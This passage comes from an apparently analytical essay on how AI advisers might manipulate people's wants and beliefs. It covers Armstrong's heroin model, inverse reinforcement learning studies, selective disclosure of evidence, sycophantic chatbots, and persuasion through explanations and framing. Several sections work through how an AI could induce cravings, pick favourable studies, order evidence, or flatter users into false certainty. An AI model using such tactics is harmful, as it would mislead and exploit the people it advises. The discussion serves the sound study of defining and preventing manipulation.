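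An AI might override someone even if it considers it very unlikely that she truly wants whatever it can make her pursue. Suppose it gives this possibility a probability of 1 per cent and gives the other 99 per cent to her ordinary wants. Left alone, she achieves a value of 0.5 in either case. If the AI induces a craving and satisfies it completely, she achieves 1 if she truly wants whatever it makes her pursue, and 0.499 if she has her ordinary wants. The expected value of inducing the craving is then 0.01 × 1 + 0.99 × 0.499, or about 0.504, which is higher than the 0.5 from leaving her alone. The AI can choose among all possible cravings, so it only has to find one that is easy to satisfy and does little damage to the wants she probably has.

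### The heroin model

A small model by Armstrong shows how an AI with a wrong assumption about rationality can treat a person worse after learning more about him. The AI's only decision is whether to force heroin on a man or leave him alone. The man then takes one of five actions, ranging from strongly seeking heroin to strongly avoiding it. These actions have almost no value in themselves, but the AI uses them as evidence of what he wants.

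The AI rates his possible attitudes to heroin from 2 (a strong liking) to −2 (a strong aversion). If he has a mild aversion, forcing the drug on him is worth −1 and refraining is worth 1. The AI also considers conditional attitudes, such as strongly wanting heroin if someone has forced it on him and mildly wanting to avoid it otherwise. If he has this attitude, forcing is worth 2 and refraining is worth 1, because in either case he gets what he then wants.

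At the start the AI thinks there is a 45 per cent chance that he has a strong aversion, a 45 per cent chance that he has a mild one, and a 10 per cent chance of anything else. The worst case for refraining is that all of the remaining 10 per cent belongs to a strong liking. Then

forcing is worth 0.45 × (−2) + 0.45 × (−1) + 0.10 × 2 = −1.15, and

refraining is worth 0.45 × 2 + 0.45 × 1 + 0.10 × (−2) = 1.15.

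The AI spreads the 10 per cent over other attitudes too, so forcing is worth less than −1.15 and refraining more than 1.15, and the AI therefore leaves him alone.

Now the AI learns how people really react. If it forces heroin on the man, he will desperately seek more, and if it doesn't, he will take moderate care to avoid the drug. The AI still assumes he is rational, meaning he seeks heroin exactly as strongly as he wants it. Only the conditional attitude fits both reactions, so the AI becomes certain that he has it. The AI now values forcing at 2 and refraining at 1, so it forces the drug on him.

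The AI's predictions are now all correct, and they have made it behave worse. It also has no reason to suspect itself of manipulation, because it treats the man's wants as a fixed fact it has discovered. Further observation will not correct the mistake, because the AI can explain any behaviour as rational if it attributes complicated enough wants to him.

A different planner would correct this, one in which forced heroin makes a person seek more of the drug whatever he wanted before. His craving would then not be evidence of what he wants, and the only evidence would be his moderate avoidance of the drug when left alone. With the same starting probabilities, refraining would be worth 1 and forcing at most (0.45 × (−1) + 0.10 × 2) / 0.55, or about −0.45. But the two planners predict the same behaviour, so the designer has to choose between them on other grounds.

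Some readers of the model objected that the addicted man may be rational. One imagined a drug whose only effect is to relieve its own very unpleasant withdrawal symptoms. A person would have no reason to start taking it but good reason to continue. If heroin is like that, the man's planner works properly and his craving is good evidence of what he now wants. The AI's mistake would then be to count creating and satisfying that want as a success.

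Another reader replaced the heroin with a sock. The AI gives a man a single sock, and he goes looking for another. The formal structure can be the same as in the heroin case, because the AI acts, the man wants something new, and his behaviour expresses that want. Yet hardly anyone would object to the gift. If the same pattern of behaviour can be acceptable in one case and terrible in the other, the difference must come from our judgement about socks and heroin, not from the pattern itself.

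These objections strengthen the case for normative assumptions, but they also add to what the assumptions must cover. A designer has to decide which responses are mistakes, and also whether the wants a person had before the influence count for more than the ones he has afterwards. One reader asked whether she could simply tell the AI that manipulation is bad. The AI would then need a definition of manipulation, which the channel rule was supposed to provide.

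The withdrawal case is especially hard for the channel rule to handle, because labelling the response correctly does not prevent the harm. Seeking relief from pain is rational by almost any standard. If the bank's adviser persuaded the saver to open an account with a ruinous exit fee, her later decision to keep it would also be rational, and an AI that planned several steps ahead could exploit such responses.

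### When the person disagrees with herself

Even when an observer knows a person's reward function exactly, it can remain unclear which of her wants count. *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) gives the example of someone deciding whether to join a gym. Joining has a reward of −1, exercising has a reward of −16, and the benefits afterwards have a reward of 30. She discounts hyperbolically, here by dividing a reward t steps away by 1 + t. Many behavioural scientists think this describes people better than the constant discount rate that most inverse reinforcement learning assumes.

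Before joining, she values the whole plan at −1 − 16/2 + 30/3 = 1. Going home is worth 0, so she joins. Once she has joined, exercise is immediate, and she values it together with its benefits at −16 + 30/2 = −1. Going home is now better, so she never exercises.

Her reluctance after joining could be a bias that defeats her plan, or a fair estimate of the effort now that she has to make it. The numbers fit both descriptions. Skalse and Abate conclude that for people who discount in this way, there is no single unambiguous sense in which one policy is better than another, so a modeller has to choose what "better" means. An AI adviser would need the same choice before reminding her of her earlier resolution, because the reminder either restores her judgement or influences her through guilt. Skalse and Abate also prove that even unlimited observation of such people generally doesn't reveal enough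 about their reward function to identify the best policy for them.

### Learning biases from data

A designer can infer much more from behaviour after making some assumptions. In *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*, Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019) tried to find out how little a designer needs to assume. Their example is a graduate student who starts writing a paper a month before the deadline, expecting it to take two weeks, and still misses the deadline. A system that attributed this to a preference for immediate rewards might infer that he enjoys writing late at night, and delete his draft so that he could do it again. Shah and colleagues wanted a system to learn from data that people underestimate how long things take, without being told to look for that bias.

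The researchers tested the idea on simulated agents that moved around small grids in which seven squares carried rewards or penalties. Some agents planned perfectly. Others were short-sighted, overconfident, underconfident or easily tempted by a nearby reward, and there were noisier versions of each. A neural network learned how the agents planned, and the researchers used it to infer which squares the agents valued. They then measured how much of the available reward a perfect planner would collect using the inferred values.

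Shah and colleagues assumed throughout that an agent plans in the same way on similar tasks. In one version they also gave the system the true rewards for 7,000 of 8,000 tasks, and the values it inferred yielded 89.5 per cent of the available reward on average. In another they gave it no rewards but started its network as a model of a perfect planner, which was then adjusted, and the figure was 86.4 per cent. When they fixed the planner in advance, it was 79.7 per cent assuming Boltzmann rationality and 67.0 per cent assuming perfect rationality.

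The learned planners did worse than an exact planner when the agent really did plan perfectly. The exact planner secured 98.1 per cent, and the network trained on known rewards only 86.9. Shah and colleagues therefore thought the loss from using a neural network outweighed the benefit of learning the biases. The loss was due to the limitations of the networks they had in 2019, and better networks could reduce it.

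The most telling result came from a version that had neither known rewards nor a rational starting point. It predicted agents' moves on new grids better than any other version. For the perfect planner, it predicted 72.4 per cent of moves correctly, compared with 63.6 per cent for the version that started from rationality. Yet the values it inferred secured only 2.6 per cent of the available reward. As the theorem would lead one to expect, it had learned to predict the agents' behaviour while learning almost nothing about what they wanted.

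The bank could use the approach with known rewards. Suppose two funds track the same share index, and one charges 0.1 per cent a year and the other 0.9. Almost everyone would accept that customers prefer to pay less for the same thing. If customers still buy the more expensive fund whenever the adviser recommends it, that is good evidence that their deference is unresponsive, at least in this choice. This is useful because the bank has settled a disputed label using some data and a widely accepted premise.

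Extending the label to other choices requires assuming that people plan the same way on similar tasks. Shah and colleagues call this a strong assumption, since people probably have different rules of thumb for different tasks. A customer might accept a recommendation about fees without thinking but consider carefully whether to move her savings out of cash. The second decision has no undisputed right answer, so the bank cannot test her deference there in the same way.

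Banerjee, Cornelisse and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating cognitive biases with attention-aware inverse planning*, had more success with a narrower problem. They modelled drivers who notice only some of the objects on the road, and tried to infer from each driver's behaviour what that driver tended to overlook. They tested the method on 1,000 simulated drivers on simple grids with ice, traffic cones and parked cars, and on 215 simulated drivers in traffic scenes recorded by the company Waymo. In the Waymo scenes, about 12 minutes of driving per driver was enough to estimate the biases reliably.

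Banerjee and colleagues tested whether a preference could explain behaviour that was actually caused by a bias. They simulated a driver who failed to notice ice, then asked a standard inverse reinforcement learning method to explain his driving by a liking for ice. The method reproduced his route poorly. This is compatible with Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem, because the theorem allows any planner, whereas Banerjee and colleagues allowed only a few kinds of planner and reward. Within that range, the data could favour the explanation that the driver did not see the ice over the explanation that he liked it.

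But Banerjee and colleagues assumed that they knew the drivers' true reward function, apart from the liking for ice in that one comparison. That is reasonable for driving, where nearly everyone wants to arrive without a crash, but much less so for a decision about retirement. On the grids, the method detected a tendency to overlook cones or ice quite well, but it did worse with a tendency to overlook parked cars, which is a potentially dangerous bias. The penalty for hitting a parked car was so large that drivers usually paid attention to it whatever their bias, so the bias rarely showed in their behaviour. Banerjee and colleagues have not yet tested the method on human drivers.

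Other researchers make assumptions about how errors change over time. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* considers people who start badly and improve with practice. It proves that some methods can infer what such people want, but that in other cases no guarantee is possible. This would help with a new investor who is learning from her mistakes, but not with a lifelong bias. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) derives exact conditions under which an inferred reward function can still be reliable despite a wrong assumption about the planner. A designer could use them to work out which mistakes would be harmless, but not which ones she had made.

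### Experimenting on people

A system could also test people instead of just watching them. Biechy, Li and colleagues (2026), in *From Observation to Intervention*, studied a simulated user who repeatedly chooses between options with unknown chances of success. The user may have a static bias, meaning she recognises a success with probability u and mistakes a failure for a success with probability v. An observer sees her choices but not their results.

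Suppose u is 0.9 and v is 0.2, and that one option succeeds 60 per cent of the time and the other 30 per cent. The biased user perceives success rates of 0.9 × 0.6 + 0.2 × 0.4 = 62 per cent and 0.9 × 0.3 + 0.2 × 0.7 = 41 per cent. An unbiased user with the same initial beliefs, choosing between options that really succeed 62 and 41 per cent of the time, would make each choice with exactly the same probability. Biechy and colleagues proved this for any number of choices. In simulations, their classifiers were right half the time, no better than chance, even with 800 choices to study.

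This result concerns uncertainty about the user's surroundings, whereas Armstrong and Mindermann's concerns uncertainty about what she wants. The bank knows what its funds have returned, which gives it an advantage over the observer in the simulation, since an observer who sees the results of choices can often tell the two users apart. But the bank cannot look up how much peace of mind a cash account gives the saver.

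Biechy and colleagues found a test that detects confirmation bias, in which people discount evidence against what they already believe. The observer makes the user's chosen option fail repeatedly. An unbiased user gives up on it, while a biased one explains the failures away and carries on. In simulations, the two became easy to distinguish after 16 rounds if the observer could force the user to keep choosing the same option, and after 27 if it could not. The same test can fail for a static bias. If a user overlooks some successes but never mistakes a failure for a success (so that v is 0), she sees repeated failures just as an unbiased user would, and the test cannot detect her bias. Biechy and colleagues leave open which tests would expose a static bias when v is above 0, as it is for the user with rates of 0.9 and 0.2.

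Even a successful test of this kind rests on the normative assumption that persisting after repeated failure is a mistake. A saver who keeps her shares through 16 bad months may be ignoring the evidence, or she may understand that share prices fluctuate. Biechy and colleagues acknowledge that a user may be acting on a correct belief, and call for tests with independently known answers. They also say that systems should never fabricate outcomes. An adviser that invented losses to find out which of its messages were manipulative would itself be manipulating its customers. Biechy and colleagues add that 16 failures in a row would drive real users away.

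### Relying on shared judgements

People constantly judge one another's mistakes, and they often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann find this hopeful. Their theorem applies to human observers as much as to machines, so if people reach similar verdicts from the same behaviour, they must share some normative assumptions that they did not get from observation. An AI might be able to use those assumptions. For example, the bank could show a panel of people how customers responded to the adviser's messages and ask which responses were sensible.

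The panel's answers are also behaviour, so the theorem applies to them. To use them, the bank must assume that the panel members say what they think and are competent to judge. That assumption is normative but fairly modest, and it might settle many easy cases. For example, hardly anyone believes that the digits of a social security number should affect what a person pays for wine.

Agreement is weaker in harder cases. Armstrong and Mindermann cite research in which Americans and Indians gave systematically different explanations of the same behaviour. They also cite a 1974 study of the Allais paradox, a set of choices between gambles in which many people violate a standard principle of decision theory. Participants disagreed about which choices were rational, and some changed their minds after hearing an argument for the other side. The order of questions can change how people describe their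 own values, and people tend to overlook their own biases. The bank's labels would therefore depend on whom it asked and how it put the question, so the partition would be stipulated even if the bank had surveyed thousands of people.

A panel would also judge particular responses, and its judgements may not yield a single label for a whole process such as deference. The panel might agree that one customer was foolish to follow the adviser's recommendation and that another, who had checked the adviser's record for years, was right to do so. The designer would still have to give deference a single label or find a way to divide it further. Horter and colleagues criticise earlier methods of correcting for bias on similar grounds. Those methods adjusted the assumed rationality of everyone who answered a given question, so they also discounted the answers of people whom the question had not misled.

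## Influence wrongly permitted: selected evidence, order and trust

An adviser that never states a falsehood can still move the saver towards a conclusion, true or not, by choosing what she sees. It can do this through each of four processes that almost any designer would label rational without consulting a panel: updating on evidence, learning from experience, deferring to a reliable source and adopting an explanation that fits the facts. Some philosophers therefore hold that manipulation often uses reason instead of bypassing it.

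### Three favourable studies out of ten

Suppose ten studies have tested a medical treatment, and five of them favour it. A study favours the treatment with probability 0.7 if the treatment works and 0.3 if it doesn't. A patient starts with a probability of 0.5 that the treatment works. If she reads all ten studies, the five on each side cancel out and her probability stays at 0.5.

A chatbot trained to promote the treatment shows her only three studies, all favourable. If she treats them as a random sample, her probability that the treatment works becomes

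0.7³ / (0.7³ + 0.3³) = 0.343 / 0.370 ≈ 0.93.

Now suppose she knows that there are ten studies, and that the chatbot would show her three favourable ones whenever three existed. She then learns only that at least three of the ten are favourable. The chance of that is 0.998 if the treatment works and 0.617 if it doesn't, so her probability becomes

0.998 / (0.998 + 0.617) ≈ 0.62.

The same three studies mean less as the number of studies grows, but only a patient who allows for selection takes this into account.

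| Studies in existence | Belief if she ignores selection | Belief if she allows for it |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.93 | 0.93 |
| 5 | 0.93 | 0.84 |
| 10 | 0.93 | 0.62 |
| 20 | 0.93 | 0.51 |

The patient who ignores selection uses an unresponsive process that looks like updating on evidence. Her belief rises to 0.93 even when three favourable studies were bound to turn up. If the human model labels all her updating as rational, the channel rule wrongly permits this process. The designer could correct this by listing "ignoring how the evidence was chosen" as a separate process and forbidding it. When the chatbot shows three studies out of ten, this process accounts for the difference between 0.93 and 0.62. When it shows all ten, there is no selection to ignore, so the process has no effect. The channel rule would therefore forbid showing only the three studies and permit showing all ten.

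The patient who allows for selection makes no mistake. The treatment works in 62 per cent of the cases in which she would see three favourable studies out of ten. But the chatbot has read all ten, which together support a probability of only 0.5. Her updating is rightly labelled rational, and the fault lies in which studies the chatbot chose to show her. Labelling her updating irrational would not fix this, because a ban on influence through it would also stop the chatbot from showing her all ten studies.

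She would also need to know how many studies exist, and patients seldom know this. If she thought it equally likely that there were three studies or ten, seeing three favourable ones would bring her probability to about 0.68, again without any error of reasoning.

### How far people allow for selection

Farina, Fréchette and colleagues (2026), in *The Selective Disclosure of Evidence*, measured how well people cope with this in an experiment with 414 students. An urn was equally likely to be red or yellow. Balls drawn from a red urn carried the letter A 45 per cent of the time, and balls from a yellow urn 10 per cent. A sender saw the urn's colour and the balls drawn from it, and could show some of the balls to a receiver but could not fake any. The receiver then estimated the probability that the urn was red. Senders earned more for higher estimates, and receivers earned more for more accurate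 ones.

When the sender had only one ball to show and it was an A, receivers put the probability at 82 per cent on average. Bayes's rule, the standard formula for updating on evidence, gives the same figure for a ball drawn at random. When the sender could pick one ball out of 50, an A was much weaker evidence, because 50 draws from even a yellow urn include at least one A 99.5 per cent of the time. Receivers lowered their estimate, but only to 64 per cent.

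Some of the remaining confidence was justified, because a minority of senders declined to show an A when the urn was yellow. Farina and colleagues therefore compared receivers with an ideal reasoner who knew how the senders had behaved. For messages that looked equally favourable, receivers lowered their confidence to account for selection by 64 to 80 per cent as much as the ideal reasoner would have.

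Real people thus seem to fall between the two patients. Their updating is partly responsive, and a label of permitted or forbidden cannot capture that. Receivers in the experiment also had an easier task than people in most conversations, because they always knew how many balls the sender had. A bank's customer, for example, does not know how many charts the adviser considered before picking one.

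In the sessions where senders could show three balls out of 50, the 17 per cent of senders who held back misleading balls earned about 51 points a round, compared with 65 for those who simply showed their best balls. Training an adviser on sales would therefore favour showing the best balls.

But selection sometimes helps the receiver. The best three balls out of ten can reveal more than three drawn at random, because a sender who can find only mediocre balls among ten probably has a yellow urn. Given how senders actually behaved, an ideal reasoner's estimates correlated with the true colour at 0.82 when senders chose three balls from ten, 0.73 when they had only three, and 0.39 when they had 50 to choose from. (A correlation of 1 would mean perfect estimates.) A ban on selecting evidence would therefore sometimes leave people with less information. Farina and colleagues find that letting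 senders show more of their evidence always helps in theory, though a reader with limited attention may not benefit.

### Explaining and manipulating by the same means

A ban on selection would also make explanation impossible. Armstrong imagines an entirely well-meaning AI that wants to tell a person something important. Like a skilled manipulator, it will simplify, leave out irrelevant details and some arguably relevant ones, stress whatever helps her understand, and play down whatever would confuse her.

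Armstrong adds that an AI could manipulate someone while telling her the whole truth, by choosing the order in which she hears it. If the chatbot presents the five favourable studies first, a patient who takes them at face value will be 98.6 per cent confident after the fifth. The other five will bring her back to 50 per cent. Under Bayes's rule the order makes no difference if she reads all ten, but it matters a great deal if she makes up her mind halfway. The chatbot could encourage her to decide early by putting the long and technical studies last.

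According to Armstrong, explanation seems to differ from manipulation only in whether the person ends up with a better understanding. But understanding is hard to measure, and an AI rewarded for producing it would have a reason to aim for particular states of mind. The reward would also depend on the result of the influence, whereas the channel rule was supposed to let designers judge the means alone.

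A commenter on Armstrong's argument gave an example in which even a better understanding leaves someone worse off. It involves a greedy learner, who always takes whichever option currently looks best. Suppose our saver chooses this way between two funds. She expects Fund A to return 1 per cent a year and Fund B 2 per cent, so she would choose B. Both estimates are too high, as the funds actually return 0.5 and 0.67 per cent, but B is still the better fund.

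The adviser now sends her accurate reports about Fund B only. If she gives her original estimate as much weight as one report, and the reports average 0.67 per cent, then after n reports she expects

(2 + 0.67n) / (1 + n) per cent.

After four reports this is about 0.93 per cent, less than the 1 per cent she still expects from A. She switches to A and loses 0.17 percentage points a year. She now knows more about the funds but has made a worse choice. The commenter thought sending her those reports for this purpose should count as manipulation.

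The saver's estimate of Fund B responded properly to the reports, and relabeling that process would not make the adviser send reports about Fund A. One could still blame her for being greedy, since a more careful investor would have looked up A as well.

The commenter was less pessimistic than Armstrong. He thought the argument showed only that naive definitions of manipulation fail, and that a good one might still exist. Armstrong accepts that extreme manipulation differs from explanation even if there is no sharp boundary between them, so banning the worst practices could still help. For instance, a designer might forbid the adviser to hide a fund's bad years without having to decide which of the adviser's charts are merely well chosen.

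### Learning from experience

*When Big Data Enables Behavioral Manipulation* (Acemoglu, Makhdoumi and colleagues, 2024) shows mathematically how a platform could exploit a user's personal experience. Such experience looks harder to manipulate than a set of studies, because the saver can see for herself how a product turns out. In the paper's model, the platform repeatedly offers a user one of several products, each either good (worth 1 to her) or bad (worth 0). Something normally goes visibly wrong with a bad product after a while, but with "glossy" bad products nothing does until the gloss wears off. The paper's example is mobile games, which attract players with sophisticated graphics and often let them succeed early.

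The user knows that glossy products exist and updates by Bayes's rule. She will pay up to her probability that the product is good, so the platform sets the price equal to that probability.

Suppose half of all products are good, half of the bad ones are glossy, and the gloss lasts almost forever. A user tries a glossy product, which is worth nothing, and starts with a probability of 0.5 that it is good. As time passes without bad news, she rules out the possibility that it is bad and not glossy, which began at 0.25. Her probability rises towards 0.5 / (0.5 + 0.25), or about 0.67, and the price rises with it.

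This does the user no harm on average as long as the platform knows no more than she does. The platform offers whichever product she thinks best until bad news arrives, and because her probabilities are right on average, she gets what she pays for. Acemoglu and colleagues then let the platform use other customers' data to work out which products are glossy at the start. They assume that the user doesn't realise it can do this, so she draws no conclusions from what it offers her.

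The platform's profits always rise, but the effect on the user depends on how long the gloss lasts. If it wears off quickly, the platform gains little from a glossy product, because the user will soon discover that it is bad. It earns more by steering her towards other products, which are more likely to be good, so both benefit. If the gloss lasts, the platform prefers glossy products, even to some that the user initially considers slightly better, because it can keep selling them. The user then loses more than the platform gains.

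A wider range of products can make this worse. If the gloss lasts and all products look about equally promising at first, the platform needs only one glossy product to exploit her. With the proportions above, a quarter of products are glossy, so a range of four has at least one glossy product 68 per cent of the time, and a range of ten has at least one 94 per cent of the time.

This model raises a problem for labelling processes permanently. The user's learning tracked quality well enough while the platform had no more information than she did, but stopped doing so once the platform acquired its data, although nothing in her mind had changed. Similarly, a designer who tested customers' learning before the bank's adviser had data on a million of them might correctly label it responsive, but that label could be wrong a year later.

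The user would be safe if she took the platform's offers as evidence. Acemoglu and colleagues mention a user who treats any offer other than the product she thinks best as a sign of manipulation. The platform then cannot use its extra information. But she would presumably also lose the good recommendations she would get when gloss is short-lived.

These results are about an idealised market and don't show how often real platforms behave this way. Several of the simplifications matter less than they may seem. For instance, the model treats every glossy product as bad, but Acemoglu and colleagues say their results still hold if bad products are just more likely to be glossy.

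### Deferring to a reliable source

The saver might instead rely on sources with a good record, but a source that is reliable on one kind of question may not be reliable on another. Suppose the bank's adviser has been right 95 times out of 100 about fees, opening hours and tax deadlines, where the bank had no reason to mislead her. She therefore gives a 95 per cent probability to its claim that the share fund is better than cash. If the adviser would make that claim whatever the fund's merits, the claim is no evidence that the fund is better and should not change her mind.

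She could also try to judge the adviser's reliability as the conversation goes on. Chandra, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians*, simulated a user who does this perfectly. Their chatbot is sycophantic, meaning it tends to support whatever the user has just said, but it isn't trying to spread any particular view.

In each round, the simulated user expresses an opinion on a yes-or-no question, and is more likely to express the view she finds more probable. The chatbot has two pieces of evidence, each with a 60 per cent chance of pointing to the truth. With probability π it reports the piece that better supports her opinion, and otherwise it picks one at random. In the version most relevant to the channel rule, the chatbot never invents anything. Chandra and colleagues ran 10,000 conversations of 100 rounds for each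 value of π and counted how often the user became at least 99 per cent sure of the wrong answer.

Simulated users who assumed that the chatbot was impartial reached false certainty significantly more often than users of a chatbot that really was impartial, even when π was only 0.1. A user who leans towards the wrong answer tends to voice it, the chatbot finds a true fact that supports it, and she leans further towards it.

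Other users knew that the chatbot might be sycophantic and estimated π as they talked. They went wrong far less often, but still significantly more often than with an impartial chatbot when π was at least 0.2. For these users, a chatbot that selected true facts was more dangerous than one that made facts up. Chandra and colleagues suggest that selection is harder to detect statistically than invention.

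Probability theory limits how often a well-informed user can be badly misled. If she starts at even odds and her expectations about π are right on average, the chance that she ever becomes 99 per cent sure of a falsehood is at most 1 in 99. No such limit applies to a user who wrongly assumes that the chatbot is impartial. A designer could help that user by labelling deference that ignores sycophancy as a bias. This label would not help the well-informed user, who already responds correctly to what the chatbot tells her. Her risk is small, but Chandra and colleagues point out that even a very slight increase in risk can be dangerous across a very large number of users.

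### Adopting an explanation

An adviser can also persuade someone only by offering a new interpretation of facts she already has. Schwartzstein and Sunderam (2019) analyse this kind of influence in *Using Models to Persuade*. They assume that a person judges an explanation by its fit, meaning how probable it makes the known facts, and adopts it if it fits at least as well as her own.

In one of their examples, an investor is considering an entrepreneur whose first two companies failed and whose next three succeeded. He starts by treating every chance of success from 0 to 1 as equally likely. If he assumes that the same chance applied to all five companies, he gives the sixth a 4/7 chance of success, or 57 per cent. The entrepreneur tells him that she learned from her failures and that only the last three companies count. If he accepts this, his estimate rises to 4/5, or 80 per cent.

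The second explanation also fits the data better, since the sequence of two failures and three successes has a probability of 8.3 per cent under it, compared with 1.7 per cent under the assumption of a constant chance. So the investor adopts it, even if the chance is in fact constant. His choice looks rational because he compared two hypotheses with the data and chose the one that fits better.

He mistakenly ignores that the entrepreneur chose her turning point after seeing the results. She could have placed it after any of the first four companies, but picked the most flattering position. An investor who began 90 per cent sure of a constant chance, divided the other 10 per cent equally among the four possible turning points, and averaged their predictions would reach about 61 per cent. Most of the entrepreneur's influence therefore came from a process that a designer could label a bias.

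The need to fit the evidence restrains persuaders somewhat. Schwartzstein and Sunderam describe a broker who wants a customer called Pat to buy a fund with high past returns. Pat believes that 20 per cent of such funds are good, and that 75 per cent of good funds and 25 per cent of bad ones have high past returns. He therefore gives this fund a 43 per cent chance of being good, and he will buy only if the chance is at least 50 per cent. If the broker claims that all good funds and no bad ones have high returns, Pat will reject the claim, because it makes high returns rarer (20 per cent) than his own view does (35 per cent). But the broker can say that all good funds and about 19 per cent of bad ones have high returns. This fits the evidence as well as Pat's own view does and raises his estimate to 57 per cent, so he buys.

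Persuaders have more freedom when the data are noisy, since a story that finds a pattern in the noise will often fit better than the truth. More data may not help, because a longer history offers more possible turning points. Competition between persuaders favours explanations that fit the past too well, and these tend to leave people close to their initial beliefs. A persuader also does better with a separate, private message for each person than with one message for everyone, which is how an AI adviser talks to its customers.

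Experiments give the theory some support. Barron and Fries, in *Narrative persuasion*, found that explanations offered by another person systematically shifted people's beliefs. How well an explanation fit the facts was a key factor in how persuasive it was, and the people offering explanations tailored them to the facts accordingly. Charles and Kendall (2025), in *Causal Narratives*, gave people stories about what caused what in a set of data. The stories changed decisions in ways that rational theory does not predict, though responses varied widely because people also built their own causal models.

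In an example from another version of *Causal Narratives*, depression leads children to use social media more, but social media has no effect on depression. A ban would therefore reduce their use without making them less depressed. Because depression and heavy use go together in the data, parents may still accept the story that social media causes depression and impose a useless ban.

Forbidding the adviser to offer explanations would be too drastic, because people often need help interpreting what they see. A patient with a page of test results, for example, may have no interpretation until a doctor supplies one. Schwartzstein and Sunderam note that an explanation can leave someone better off than her own first guess would, but still worse off than the truth would.

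Their theory also assumes that people can judge explanations but rarely think of new ones. Even if the saver corrects perfectly for the adviser's freedom to choose a story, she still has only the stories that someone has told her. The bank could label uncritical acceptance of a story that fits the evidence well as a bias, and the adviser would then have to stop exploiting it. But no way of dividing the saver's mind into rational and biased processes would make the adviser mention the less flattering explanations too. For that, the bank would need a rule about the content of messages.

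## Influence wrongly forbidden: emotion, framing and rules of thumb

A cautious designer could close some of these loopholes by approving fewer processes. She might allow the adviser to use only explicit argument, and forbid it to influence people through emotion, framing or rules of thumb. But this would also rule out processes that look irrational but still respond to reasons.

Graphic smoking warnings can help smokers respond better to reasons they already have, although the warnings give them no new facts. A smoker may know that lung disease is common and terrible but still give it hardly any weight when she lights a cigarette. A picture of a diseased lung improves her response if it frightens her about as much as the facts warrant.

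Her fear is not fully responsive, though. An equally gruesome picture would frighten her even if the disease struck only one smoker in a million, because this kind of fear depends much more on how bad an outcome is than on how likely it is. A designer who labels all fear the same way, as rational or as irrational, must therefore either let an AI terrify people about tiny risks or forbid it from giving a fair warning about smoking.

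Moral persuasion raises a similar problem. People who appeal to the Golden Rule ask someone to imagine being on the receiving end of what she is about to do, and this often relies more on feelings than on facts. If the saver told the adviser that she meant to hide a debt from her husband, the adviser might ask how she would feel if he hid one from her. The question contains no evidence, but imagining her husband's distress may be how she notices that it is a reason not to hide the debt. A partition that counted empathy as a bias would forbid the question but let the adviser quote a survey of how spouses react to hidden debts.

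Asking ordinary people to label which emotional responses are biases may not help. El-Sayed, Akbulut and colleagues (2024), in *A Mechanism-Based Approach to Mitigating Harms from Persuasive Generative AI*, cite research suggesting that people often take being rational to mean leaving emotions out of a decision, even when considering them would make them better off. Telling people to "be rational" can therefore steer them away from their best choice. People who think this way would probably label too many emotional responses as biases.

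### Trust and rules of thumb

A pharmacist tells a customer to take her tablets with food, and she does so without asking for evidence. Klenk (2024), in *Ethics of generative AI and manipulation*, uses testimony of this kind as a counterexample to the idea that influence is manipulative when it bypasses conscious deliberation. People often accept what a credible source tells them without questioning it, and hardly anyone would call that manipulation. The customer's deference responds to reasons as long as the pharmacist gives the advice because it is correct. The deference of the bank's customers did not respond to reasons, since they would have bought any fund the adviser recommended.

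Klenk's other counterexample is the recognition heuristic, a rule of thumb by which people choose the option they have heard of. Someone guessing which of two foreign cities is larger will often be right if she picks the one she recognises, because large cities appear in the news more. Klenk points out that relying on the heuristic is rational when recognition correlates with what the person is trying to judge. An AI that prompts someone to use the heuristic in such cases need not be manipulating her.

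The best general defence of such shortcuts is that thinking takes time and effort. According to theories of resource rationality, a good way of deciding is one that makes good use of a person's limited capacity for thought. Suppose the fund the saver recognises is the better of two funds 80 per cent of the time, and an hour of careful comparison would raise this to 95 per cent. If the better fund is worth £40 more to her, the hour gains her 0.15 × £40 = £6 on average, and she may sensibly prefer to do something else. If it is worth £4,000 more, the hour gains her £600 on average. The same heuristic is therefore a good use of her time when the difference is £40 and a poor one when it is £4,000.

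A partition that treats every shortcut as a bias would have the adviser push her to analyse both decisions carefully, leaving her less time for the one that matters. The analysis might also be no more accurate than the shortcut. El-Sayed and colleagues define manipulation partly as exploiting biases and heuristics, but they also mention the psychologist Gerd Gigerenzer's view that intuition and experience often lead to better decisions than complex analysis when a situation is uncertain. Their definition partly allows for this, because it covers only influence likely to subvert or degrade a person's decision-making.

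Some apparent biases are side effects of abilities that people need. *When and why framing effects are neither errors nor mistakes* (McKenzie, Sher and colleagues, 2025) describes a drawing of two tables whose tops have exactly the same shape on the page. One top looks longer and narrower than the other because the visual system interprets the drawing as a scene with depth, and in a real scene that table would very probably be longer. A man who lost his sight at the age of three and regained it 40 years later does not see this illusion. He avoids the error only because he has trouble interpreting images in three dimensions, which is a serious handicap outside the laboratory.

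However, somebody drew those tables, and an illustrator who understands depth cues can mislead normal viewers at will. Rules of thumb have the same weakness. The saver's recognition was a good guide because better funds tended to become better known. If the adviser mentions a poor fund by name in every conversation for a month, she will recognise it for a reason unrelated to its quality. A rule that was right four times out of five can then be wrong every time, since the adviser decides which name to repeat. The argument from limited thought shows only that a shortcut works well on average in ordinary surroundings, not in surroundings that someone has arranged to make it fail.

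Parmer (2023), in *Nudges, Nudging, and Self-Guidance Under the Influence*, accepts that many heuristics are good rules to reason with, and that a person can drop one when she thinks there is a better way to decide. But Parmer also accepts that someone who designs her choices can rely on her to guide herself towards the designer's ends. Being able to drop a heuristic protects her only if she notices that her surroundings have changed, and an adviser that quietly repeated a name would give her little reason to notice.

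### What a choice of words reveals

Some evidence suggests that patients are more likely to choose an operation if the surgeon says 90 per cent of patients survive it than if he says 10 per cent die. The two statements describe the same outcomes, so a designer would probably label this response a bias and forbid the adviser to exploit it. Many researchers would agree, because they think a basic requirement of rationality is that equivalent descriptions should lead to the same choice.

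Sher and McKenzie (2006) argue in *Information Leakage from Logically Equivalent Frames* that this requirement needs a stricter idea of equivalence. Two descriptions, or frames, are logically equivalent if each is true whenever the other is. They are information equivalent only if a listener can infer nothing relevant from the speaker's choice between them. Surgeons do not choose their words at random, so "90 per cent survive" may suggest that this is a good rate for such an operation.

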